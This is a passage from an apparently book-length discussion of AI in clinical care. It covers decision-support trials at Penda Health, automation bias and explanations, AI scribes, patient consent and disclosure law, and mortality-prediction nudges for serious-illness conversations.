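Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses the third arrangement. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Michigan Public (2026) describes one of them, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult, a tool that checks her work, with the referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says the child would otherwise have gone home.

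*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sends what the clinician has written so far to GPT-4o each time they finish a part of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on, though the clinician still makes the decision.

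Penda took several attempts to find the right moment to run the check. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert. Missing details of the patient's history initially did too, but this produced far too many alerts, so Penda relaxed that rule. Clinicians also needed the green tick, because without it they sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

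An earlier version gave feedback only when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The automatic version covered every visit. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without it over 39,849 visits, and doctors reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which group each came from. The study found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

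*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better when their clinician had AI Consult. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The researchers counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or came to harm. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. Some clinics contributed many more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio favoured the tool, at 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with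 a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients in the first two weeks. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was ambitious when only one patient in fifty had that outcome. Reviewers judged the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool (odds ratios of about 1.7), but clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care. Consultations were slightly longer with the tool, though the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

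Clinicians' responses to the red alerts may explain part of the disappointing result. An expert panel examined 1,000 of the alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of these the clinician must have set aside some or all of the advice. In the earlier study, Penda had coached clinicians and shown them how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues', incentives that the trial did not add. The share of visits in that study that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts.

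The absence of an alert can also reassure clinicians too much. In the earlier study, reviewers found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last colour for the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where its last colour for treatment was green. Reviewers often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain. A green tick means only that the model found nothing wrong in what the clinician had written. If the doctor writes that the woman tripped, the note is consistent, and only the pulse of 38 could set off an alert.

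Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, has proposed a different trigger, in which advice appears only when the clinician is unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that he based this on a study of 227 radiologists, in which AI help did not improve accuracy on average. It worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI confident, and uncertain AI advice did harm. This trigger would spare clinicians much useless advice, but a doctor who is sure that the woman tripped would never see the AI's advice, so an error alert suits that doctor better.

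### Questions, objections and forced reflection

In 1983, Perry Miller described ATTENDING, a program that took an anaesthetist's plan and commented on its risks. Such a program can give the clinician something to think about without supplying an answer to copy. For the woman with the broken hip, it might display her pulse and the question "Could a slow heart rate have caused the fall?"

A question like that still influences the clinician, and it is useful only if the pulse reading is right. A model required to object to every plan would also object to good plans, and some clinicians would abandon those plans as a result. Objections are easier to weigh when each cites a fact in the record that the clinician can check.

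There is little direct evidence of how much criticism adds. The system that Everett and colleagues built criticised both its own diagnoses and the doctor's, but they did not compare it with a version that offered no criticism. They credit its collaborative design for the improvement, which plain GPT-4 had not produced in an earlier trial with the same cases. That may be right, but the doctors in the two trials also differed. About a third of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The later trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), also reports that the system failed to display the comparison in 10% of the cases where the doctor answered first.

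Many doctors will not argue with a model even when they can. In the group that answered first, 14 of the 43 doctors typed nothing beyond what the instructions required, yet all 14 changed an answer after seeing the model's. Some designers therefore require users to reflect. The software may withhold the model's answer until users have committed to their own, impose a short wait, or prompt them for a finding that does not fit the diagnosis.

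Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such "cognitive forcing" designs in 2021, in an online experiment where 199 people had to reduce the carbohydrate in meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less and rated the most helpful designs worst. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, although they may need such designs least.

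The dislike is understandable. A forced pause takes time in every case but helps only when the model makes an error the user would otherwise have missed. Suppose a model is wrong in one case in 20 and answering first adds 90 seconds, roughly the difference among the doctors who followed the instructions in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Clinicians would then spend an extra half hour per model error, including errors they would have noticed anyway. That time is easy to justify when the decision is whether to operate on a dying woman, but hard to justify for every repeat prescription.

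Doctors do not always resent the extra step. In that trial, 98% of those who had to answer first said they enjoyed working with the tool. But they were paid volunteers with no patients waiting, and doctors in a busy hospital are likely to be less tolerant of the delay.

### Accuracy figures and warnings

A milder approach is to leave the order alone and change what appears beside the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 doctors with AI training. Each considered six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious, deliberate errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to set rough expectations. The other rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic-light colour, based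 on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a worthwhile gain from information they can read at a glance. Because the same doctors saw both cues, the trial cannot show which of them helped. The rating of the individual recommendation seems more likely to have helped, since doctors cannot use a general accuracy figure to identify which cases need a second look.

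The traffic light may catch fewer errors in practice than in the study, because the researchers planted errors by altering sound advice, and other models may find such changes fairly easy to detect. Models can also make the same mistake, in which case the light turns green for a wrong answer and gives the doctor one more reason to accept it. Before relying on such a light, a hospital should take past cases in which its own model was wrong and count how often the light would have been green.

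The wording of an accuracy figure also matters. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to sort tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, supposedly to diagnose a disease. An AI made suggestions and was consistently wrong about one kind of sample. The researchers told some students that it was wrong 20% of the time, told others that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the rest no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but students who were told the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later sorted samples without it.

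A general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced the harm in a second experiment. In a third experiment, people who had both the warning and the AI made more errors than people who had only the warning, so the warning had not removed the harm entirely.

People could do the task well unaided, so the AI could add little except mistakes. In much of medicine, the model can provide information the clinician lacks, and a warning that makes clinicians warier of all its advice will deprive some patients of good advice. The Danish family doctors who largely ignored an accurate test result because it came from an AI had little need for such a warning. If a model is right 92% of the time, it seems sensible to display that it is wrong in 8 cases out of 100 and, if known, for which patients. Few warnings should appear in every case, or clinicians will stop reading them.

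### Why explanations can backfire

In an influential early experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect (summarised by Bokov, Panin and colleagues in *AI Consilium*, 2026). The result was discouraging for developers and regulators, who have often hoped that clinicians would catch a model's mistakes if they could see its reasons.

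Language models write fluent explanations, which may make matters worse. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each, with five possible drugs per case. The students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw an explanation. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

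Khanna and colleagues argue that this happens because a language model writes equally persuasive explanations for right and wrong answers. A human colleague's hesitant or muddled explanation is often a clue that something is wrong. A reader who looks for the same clue in a model's explanation finds none and grows more confident. Explanations raised the students' measured certainty from 0.84 to 0.89 even when GPT-4o was wrong.

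On average, the explanations still helped. Weighting the two effects by how often the model was right gives a gain of about 3.3 points (0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9). If the effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on balance with any model that is right more than 44% of the time. But explanations of wrong advice reduced accuracy by 12.4 points among the more competent students who were suitably unsure of their answers, the people a hospital would most want to catch the model's errors.

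Explanations of wrong advice still lowered students' performance when the model showed its uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommendation and others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities left students unsure and the explanation then swayed them towards the wrong drug.

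Other evidence is more favourable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses had no clear benefit. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis too in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% when the wrong diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning.

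Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65% of cases. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though this also removed many of the cases where help mattered most.

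The two experiments may have had different results because the radiologists had the scan in front of them. If a step mentioned fluid around the lung, they could look for it. The students could check the facts of the case, but had to take the argument about which drug to prefer largely on trust. An explanation is therefore most useful when it leads the clinician to evidence that the model did not write. The clinician still has to read that evidence closely, because citations can mislead, as they did in the CORA experiment. Bokov and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may justify an answer after the fact and leave out what actually produced it.

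The screen should show the nursing home's entry about the woman's fall beside the summary's statement that she tripped. If staff wrote only that they found her on the floor next to a rug, the doctor will see at once that nobody knows why she fell.

### A sequence for the hip-fracture case

No trial has tested a complete sequence for a decision like hers. The following one combines the arrangements according to what each does well.

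1. **See her first.** The doctor treats her pain, asks what she remembers from just before the fall, and asks whether she still feels as she did about hospital. Until then the software shows no summary or recommendation. Only an alert about something that cannot wait, such as a pulse of 38, may appear.
2. **Run the model separately.** Meanwhile, the model works from the original nursing-home entries, the test results and the vital signs. It does not receive the doctor's opinion, and its answer stays hidden.
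3. **Record a short first view.** The doctor writes two or three lines on why she fell, what she seems to want, and what the doctor is inclined to do. "Not sure yet" is an acceptable entry.
4. **Show the differences.** The screen starts with the points on which the doctor and the model disagree, each with a link to the evidence. It gives the risk of death in both directions: of 100 patients like her, about 20 die within 30 days and 80 do not.
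5. **Set out options with conditions.** The screen lists surgery and comfort care without ranking them, and states what would make each one unsuitable and what the team still needs to find out.
6. **Answer one objection.** The model raises the most important fact that the doctor's view leaves unexplained. The doctor answers it in a sentence, or goes back and asks her.

The fifth step draws on the lung cancer system that Wang and colleagues tested. For a 68-year-old on continuous oxygen whose cancer had perhaps returned, the system presented cautious radiotherapy, more intensive treatment and comfort-focused care as options, and named the test results that would favour one over another. Physicians who used it scored 20.6 points higher than unaided physicians on setting out the possible treatments and the conditions for each. Since a ranked list seems to steer doctors towards its first item,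 the options for the woman should stay unranked until she has said what matters to her.

The sequence might add a few minutes to a decision that will shape the rest of her life. If she were bleeding heavily, the team would skip most of the steps and act.

Recording a first opinion before seeing the model's advice can also become a formality. The clearest sign is that doctors type the same phrase for every patient in five seconds, or write their opinion after reading the model's answer on a colleague's screen. Another is that first opinions differ from the model's as often as before, but final decisions always match it. If nobody ever revises a first opinion, that suggests doctors have stopped reading the output. Time stamps and the number of alerts that clinicians dismiss within a second or two can reveal some of this.

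A fall in the number of alerts is harder to interpret, because clinicians can learn what to type to get a green tick without improving their care. At Penda, the share of visits in which an early check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, and they may well be right, but confirming it would require someone to compare the notes with the patients.

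When first opinions have become a formality, a longer form will probably make things worse. The hospital should ask for them only when the clinician has met the patient and the decision is hard to reverse, and senior doctors should discuss the entries with the people who wrote them. If a junior doctor knows that someone will ask why she thought the woman had blacked out, she has a reason to write down what she actually thinks.

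## Listening to the patient and deciding together

While the doctor asks the 84-year-old woman about her fall, a phone on the bedside table may be recording the conversation for an AI scribe. The scribe drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. It makes no recommendations about her hip, but the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nursing home will all rely on the note.

### What AI scribes give back

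A doctor who types during a consultation spends much of it looking at a screen. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, found that studies consistently report one benefit of AI scribes, which is that clinicians look at the patient and listen instead of typing. Three randomised trials have measured how scribes affect clinicians' time and exhaustion.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), by Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared two AI scribes with ordinary note-writing among 238 physicians over two months. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial in which 66 clinicians began using a scribe at randomly assigned times. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 160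 clinicians tried two scribes in turn, with no comparison group working unaided by a scribe.

| Trial | Time | Exhaustion and burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | One scribe cut note-writing time by 9.5%; the other made no significant difference | Scores improved somewhat with both |
| Afshar and Baumann | About 22 minutes a day less on notes | Fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale |
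| Chowdhury and colleagues | One scribe saved three minutes a day more than the other; after-hours work hardly changed | Scores fell with both |

The relief is probably real, although clinicians rated their own exhaustion and knew whether they had a scribe. The time savings are less certain. In the second trial, clinicians appeared to work half an hour less outside their hours each day, but Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* notes that this result was no longer significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of daily figures.

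Clinicians in that trial typically saw 50 patients a week. If they had given their patients all the time they saved on notes, each patient would have gained about two minutes. Sauerbrei (2024), in *The Efficient Doctor-Patient Relationship*, found no convincing evidence that time saved by AI goes to patients in this way. Some of it may go to seeing more patients. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of five US institutions that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Scribe users saw slightly more patients, which brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician, and spent about as long as the others on records after hours.

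Better attention might help patients even if the consultation doesn't last longer. Afshar and Baumann report interviews with 20 patients who found their clinicians more present and their explanations clearer. The researchers had invited 856 people, so the 20 who took part may have been unusually interested or satisfied. Patel, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience*, surveyed 8,120 patients after clinic visits. Patients whose clinician used a scribe were slightly more satisfied with the time they were given (odds ratio 1.13). If 80 in 100 patients would be satisfied without a scribe, about 82 would be with one. The researchers found no difference in how patients rated the clinician's communication or attention, or how well they understood what they were told.

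### What the note can lose

AI scribes make mistakes that a tired reader can easily miss. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. The scribe dropped "null" and recorded the damage as present. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, collected this and similar errors, which patients themselves had often noticed.

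Estimates of how good the notes are differ widely. In a study of five simulated consultations, notes from 11 AI scribes scored up to 23 points lower on a 50-point scale than notes by 18 human note takers, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The human note takers may have taken more care than a busy doctor would. In the trial that Afshar and Baumann describe, notes scored 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but a language model did the scoring. They warn that a vendor can change its scribe without notice, so a hospital that checked the notes in week 2 can't assume they are as good in week 15.

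A correct note can still leave out something important. Gordon Schiff, an American primary care doctor, points out that vendors design AI scribes to omit "chitchat", though doctors often learn from it how a patient lives. Ursin and Salloch reply that doctors have rarely written such talk down either. They worry more that people will change how they speak once they know what the software records. Scribes also tend to misunderstand people with strong accents or speech impairments, so their notes may be worst for the patients doctors already find hardest to understand.

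Writing a note is also a way of thinking. A doctor who has to explain the woman's fall in a sentence may notice that she never said she tripped. Voigt (2026), in *The AI scribe and the disappearing hand*, argues that doctors have to decide what mattered when they compose a note, but only approve decisions already made when they review a polished draft. Ursin and Salloch take this seriously but point out that typing is not reasoning, and that a doctor freed from typing may have more attention for the diagnosis.

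*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Notes drafted by AI scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms, yet doctors using AI scribes were less likely to make a new diagnosis, prescribe an antidepressant or refer the patient than doctors working without a scribe in the same period (adjusted odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). Perhaps the doctors signed the notes without absorbing the contents. But doctors with human scribes are also spared the writing, and they showed no clear drop in these actions (0.97, 0.85 to 1.11). Another possibility is that the AI recorded mild symptoms that a doctor would have judged not worth treating or writing down. The study did not follow the patients to see who fared better.

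A hospital can keep much of the benefit by dividing the note between the scribe and the doctor. The scribe drafts the history and examination findings, and the doctor writes the assessment of what is wrong and why before seeing a draft of it. Ursin and Salloch similarly recommend that scribes prompt doctors for their conclusions instead of filling them in. For a decision like the woman's, the doctor should also record one or two sentences in the patient's own words and read them back to her, because "Does not wish to be readmitted" could mean that she dislikes hospital food or that she would rather die than go back.

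### Whose goal the ranking serves

When the doctor has listened to the patient and turns to the treatment options, an AI model may already have ranked them. Rosalind McDougall, an Australian bioethicist, examined such rankings in a 2019 article called *Computer knows best?*, using the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. Any ranking needs a standard for what makes one treatment better than another, and McDougall took Watson's standard to be longer life. Some patients would give up months of life to avoid suffering, so a system that ranks by survival makes a value judgement on the patient's behalf before anyone has asked her. McDougall feared that such systems would bring back the paternalism of "doctor knows best", and that patients would find it harder to challenge because the ranking looks like a fact.

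The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused evidence-based advice with a decision. A doctor and patient who see a ranking can still choose the option ranked second. He also argued that machine learning could make treatment more personal by predicting outcomes for the individual patient instead of the average one.

A ranking influences people, although Di Nucci is right that it does not force them to choose a particular option. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists often repeated the first diagnosis on a list even though it was wrong. And even a highly personalised prediction of survival doesn't help a patient who cares more about something else.

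McDougall proposed "value-flexible" versions of such systems, which would rank the options by what each patient says matters to her. Language models now make it easy to ask patients this, but the woman may need to hear what each option offers before she can answer. So it may be better to show her which option would best serve each goal and let her respond. The Dutch study of frail patients by Loggers and colleagues gives a rough guide to this in her case.

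| If she most wants | What happened to patients in the study | Option it favours |
|---|---|---|
| To live longer | 25% died within 30 days with surgery, 83% without | Surgery |
| To get about again | 19 of 66 who could do so before the fracture could do so after surgery | Surgery, though the odds are poor |
| To have less pain | 67% were in pain after a week with surgery, 88% without | Probably surgery |
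| To be in her own room | Not measured, but an operation means a hospital stay | Comfort care |

Three of the four goals favour an operation, so a recommendation to operate is defensible. But the fourth goal is the one she has told the nursing home about.

### What to tell her, and what to ask

Telling a patient that AI is in use differs from asking her permission, and a hospital may owe her one without the other.

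A doctor should ask the patient before using an AI scribe to record her. The scribe captures her voice, often on a company's computers, and she may hold back if she dislikes being recorded this way. Lawrence and colleagues studied consent and found that patients were likely to hold back when talking about their mental or sexual health, according to HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self censor* (2026). Of the 103 patients surveyed, 98.1% thought it very important to know who could access recordings, and many wanted a clear way to opt out.

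Patients' willingness to consent depends heavily on how much they are told. In the same study, 81.6% were willing to consent after a basic description, but only 55.3% after hearing about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. In the trial that Afshar and Baumann describe, only 22 patients declined, fewer than one in a thousand recorded visits. This high rate of consent may show that patients were comfortable, that few of them knew enough to object, or that it is hard to refuse a doctor who is about to treat you.

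Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) found that GPs and hospitals gave patients mixed messages about whether they would seek consent. Cullen's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (2026) reports that visits in Australia often begin with "Do you mind if I use AI?", which doesn't tell patients they will be recorded. A better question would be: "I'd like to record our talk so that software can draft my notes. I'll check them. It's fine to say no, and you can ask me to stop at any point." TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening* also relays researchers' advice that staff should raise the subject more than once, for example when the patient books, and that patients should be able to agree for some kinds of visit and not others.

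Opinions differ more about models that advise the doctor. The law professor Glenn Cohen concluded in 2020 that US law on informed consent would generally not require doctors to mention them, just as doctors need not list the textbooks they consulted. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley has argued that doctors have no ethical duty to disclose them either, and that disclosure could let doctors shift responsibility for a bad tool onto the patient. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to refuse AI in their diagnosis and treatment planning altogether. Michelle Mello and two co-authors argued in 2025 that the duty to tell patients should depend on how much harm a tool could do and whether patients could act on the information.

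The middle position seems the most workable. Patients don't benefit from a list of every program used to process a blood test. But if a doctor gives weight to a model's recommendation to operate, the patient should hear about it before she chooses, so that she can ask what it is based on and whether it fits her. Hatherley's warning still applies, because telling her about an unreliable model does not make it acceptable.

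A patient can easily refuse an AI scribe, since the doctor can write the note by hand. A doctor can also leave a risk score unopened, but cannot forget one they have already seen. In other cases, refusing AI has drawbacks. A woman who refused it in the Swedish screening trial's clinics would have needed two radiologists to read her images, and the trial suggests they would have been slightly less likely to find a cancer. She should be free to make that choice if the clinic can offer it, and staff should tell her that it may make a cancer slightly less likely to be found. Where software is built into the only scanner, staff should tell patients that the hospital cannot offer the scan without it.

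### The rules in force

US states have mostly written rules about telling patients, and the rules have large gaps.

| State | What the law requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2025 | A notice on messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written, with a way to reach a person | Messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed |
| Texas, since September 2025 and January 2026 | Clinicians who use AI in diagnosis must review its records and tell patients; a second law extends disclosure to AI used in treatment and other health services | Any general right to refuse |
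| Illinois, since August 2025 | Therapists must get consent before AI records or transcribes a session, and may not let AI make therapeutic decisions | Medical care outside therapy |

*Should You Get Written Consent Before Using an AI Scribe?*, a guide for medical practices by the vendor EasyDocForms, lists penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 per violation under the earlier Texas law. It also says that therapists in Illinois can't meet the consent rule by just adding a sentence to their general terms. California's exemption applies even when a doctor only glances at a draft before sending it, which is common, so a patient there may receive many AI-written messages without ever seeing a notice.

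In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in certain decisions that seriously affect them. The right applies to a list of high-risk uses that includes sorting emergency patients by urgency. It does not cover most diagnostic software, which is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list. The right was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on which it depends, to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, so patients may not be able to rely on it until then.

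EU data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. This may apply even when a doctor signs every decision, because in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. Nobody has settled how far this ruling applies in medicine, including whether it covers a recommendation that a surgeon approves in under a minute.

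Even where no AI law applies, a doctor who proposes an operation has to explain its risks and the alternatives. That older duty helps the woman with the broken hip more than a notice that the hospital uses AI.

### How patients respond when they are told

Telling patients that a doctor uses AI can make them think less of the doctor. Moritz Reis and two co-authors showed 1,276 US adults invented advertisements for family doctors. Some mentioned that the doctor used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration, and others did not mention AI. People rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment with them, even when the AI was used only for administration. The differences were a few tenths of a point on five-point scales. The participants knew nothing else about the doctors, so patients who have seen the same doctor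 for years may react differently.

A similar penalty applies to written messages. Many hospitals now have a language model draft replies to patients' questions for their doctors. In a survey by Joanna Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University, more than 1,400 people rated replies to invented patient messages. They preferred the AI's drafts to human-written ones by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written the reply lowered their satisfaction by about 0.1 points, so the AI's replies kept most of their advantage.

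Telling patients that AI was used in a message makes them slightly less satisfied with it, but a hospital can reasonably accept that to avoid misleading them. Patients may also find out later, and Pickover (2026), in *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools*, reports Healthwatch England's warning that AI scribes could undermine trust if patients don't know what the tools are doing. Explaining what the AI is for may also help. Ursin and Salloch cite an industry survey in which 57% of people favoured AI if it meant less screen time and more direct contact with their doctor.

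Clinicians may also send AI-drafted messages without correcting their errors, a risk that the patients in such surveys can't see. In one simulation, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, some with planted errors, and sent more than a third of the flawed drafts unedited. The drafts may not save time either. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, describes a study in which they made no difference to time but did reduce clinicians' workload and exhaustion.

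Patients like the drafts partly for their warmth. If the woman's son writes to ask how long she has left, a draft might begin by saying how hard this must be for him. A doctor who has read that and means it can send it honestly, but sending it unread lets him believe that someone felt for him when nobody did. Doctors should send only what they have read and would be willing to say in person, and they should answer a question like his by phone.

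### When the family has asked a chatbot

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. Many patients therefore arrive with an answer, and some are already convinced it is right.

People can get poor answers even when they use a good model. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the language models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. They often left out important details and did not always pick the right one of the model's suggestions. The models dated from 2024. Newer ones respond with more questions and probably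 do better, but their answers still depend on what the user tells them.

Suppose the woman's son has asked a chatbot about broken hips. It told him that surgeons usually operate within a day or two and that delay is dangerous, and he now thinks the hospital is giving up on his mother. The chatbot was right about most patients, so telling him not to trust the internet would be mistaken as well as rude. The doctor should ask to see what he typed. If he wrote "my mum is 84 and has broken her hip", the doctor can show him that the question left out her heart failure, the blackout and what she has said about hospital.

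The son may also have found something useful. If the chatbot's question about fainting reminds him that his mother had a dizzy spell last month, he can tell the doctor about a symptom that nobody had written down. A doctor who changes course because of a chatbot's suggestion should say so. One who disagrees should explain why in terms the son can check, and offer a second opinion if he is still unconvinced. But his mother can speak for herself, so neither he nor the chatbot can make the decision for her.

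### At the bedside

An injection near the hip has eased the patient's pain, and her son has gone to find coffee. When the doctor asked about the fall, she said she remembered getting up from her chair and then nothing until she was on the floor. The doctor now starts by telling her she has a part in what happens next: "There are two reasonable ways to look after you from here, and I need your help to choose between them."

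Then the doctor tells her about the model and its limits. "We have a computer program that compares you with other people who've broken a hip. It suggests an operation. But it hasn't taken into account that you blacked out, and it has no information about what you want." If the doctor said only that "the system recommends surgery", she might think the decision had already been made.

The figures come next, if she wants them. "Out of 100 people like you, about 20 die within a month. Nearly all of those 100 had the operation. Your blackout may make it riskier for you. Most people as frail as you don't move around as well afterwards as they did before. Without the operation, most die within a few weeks. We'd treat your pain the whole time, though it might still hurt when we move you." The last sentence is easy to leave out, but if she chose comfort care without hearing it, her choice would not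 be properly informed.

Before recommending anything, the doctor asks about her earlier refusals, because she made them before she broke her hip. "You told the nurses that you didn't want to come back to hospital. Do you still feel that way, now that this has happened?" The doctor then gives her time to answer. If she goes quiet, it may help to ask, "What worries you most?"

She might answer that her husband died on a ward, and that she wants to be in her own room, where she can see the garden. The doctor can then base a recommendation on what matters to her: "You've told me that being in your own room matters more to you than living longer. An operation would keep you here for days and probably wouldn't get you back on your feet. So I think we should take you home and concentrate on keeping you comfortable. Have I got that right?"

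She might have said instead that she dreads the pain every time somebody turns her in bed. The doctor would then use the same figures to recommend surgery: "An operation gives you the best chance of hurting less when we move you, even if you don't walk again." The model also ranked surgery first, but the doctor would be recommending it because of what the patient said, not because of the ranking.

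Either way, the doctor asks her to say in her own words what she has chosen and what she expects to happen, which shows whether she has understood. She can still change her mind. With her permission, the doctor then explains the decision to her son, starting with what she said.

Afterwards the scribe's draft reads "Patient declined surgery." The doctor replaces this with: "Wants to be in her own room and says 'I'm not dying on a ward like Jim.' Knows she will probably die within weeks. The program recommended surgery without information about her blackout or her wishes. I recommended comfort care and she agreed." The nurse looking after her that night will know what she asked for and why.

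## Serious illness and patients who cannot speak for themselves

The woman with the broken hip could tell the doctor what she wanted. Many seriously ill people never have that conversation while they are well enough, and someone else later has to decide for them. Predictive models may help with both problems. One kind estimates which patients may die soon, so that a doctor can ask about their goals while they can still answer. Another estimates what a patient who can no longer communicate would have chosen.

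### A score that prompts a conversation

Most people with cancer die without a recorded discussion of their goals, partly because oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a reminder system at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania in 2019. It was a stepped-wedge trial, in which all the clinics began with their usual practice and a few more started using the system every four weeks, in random order.

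Every Thursday, a model used health records to estimate the risk of dying within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Clinicians received a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, all at least 10%. The list described them as patients who might benefit from a "serious illness conversation", a structured talk about what they understand of their illness and what matters to them. A weekly email compared each clinician's number of conversations with colleagues' numbers. Clinicians who had not opted out also received a text message reminder on the morning of the appointment.

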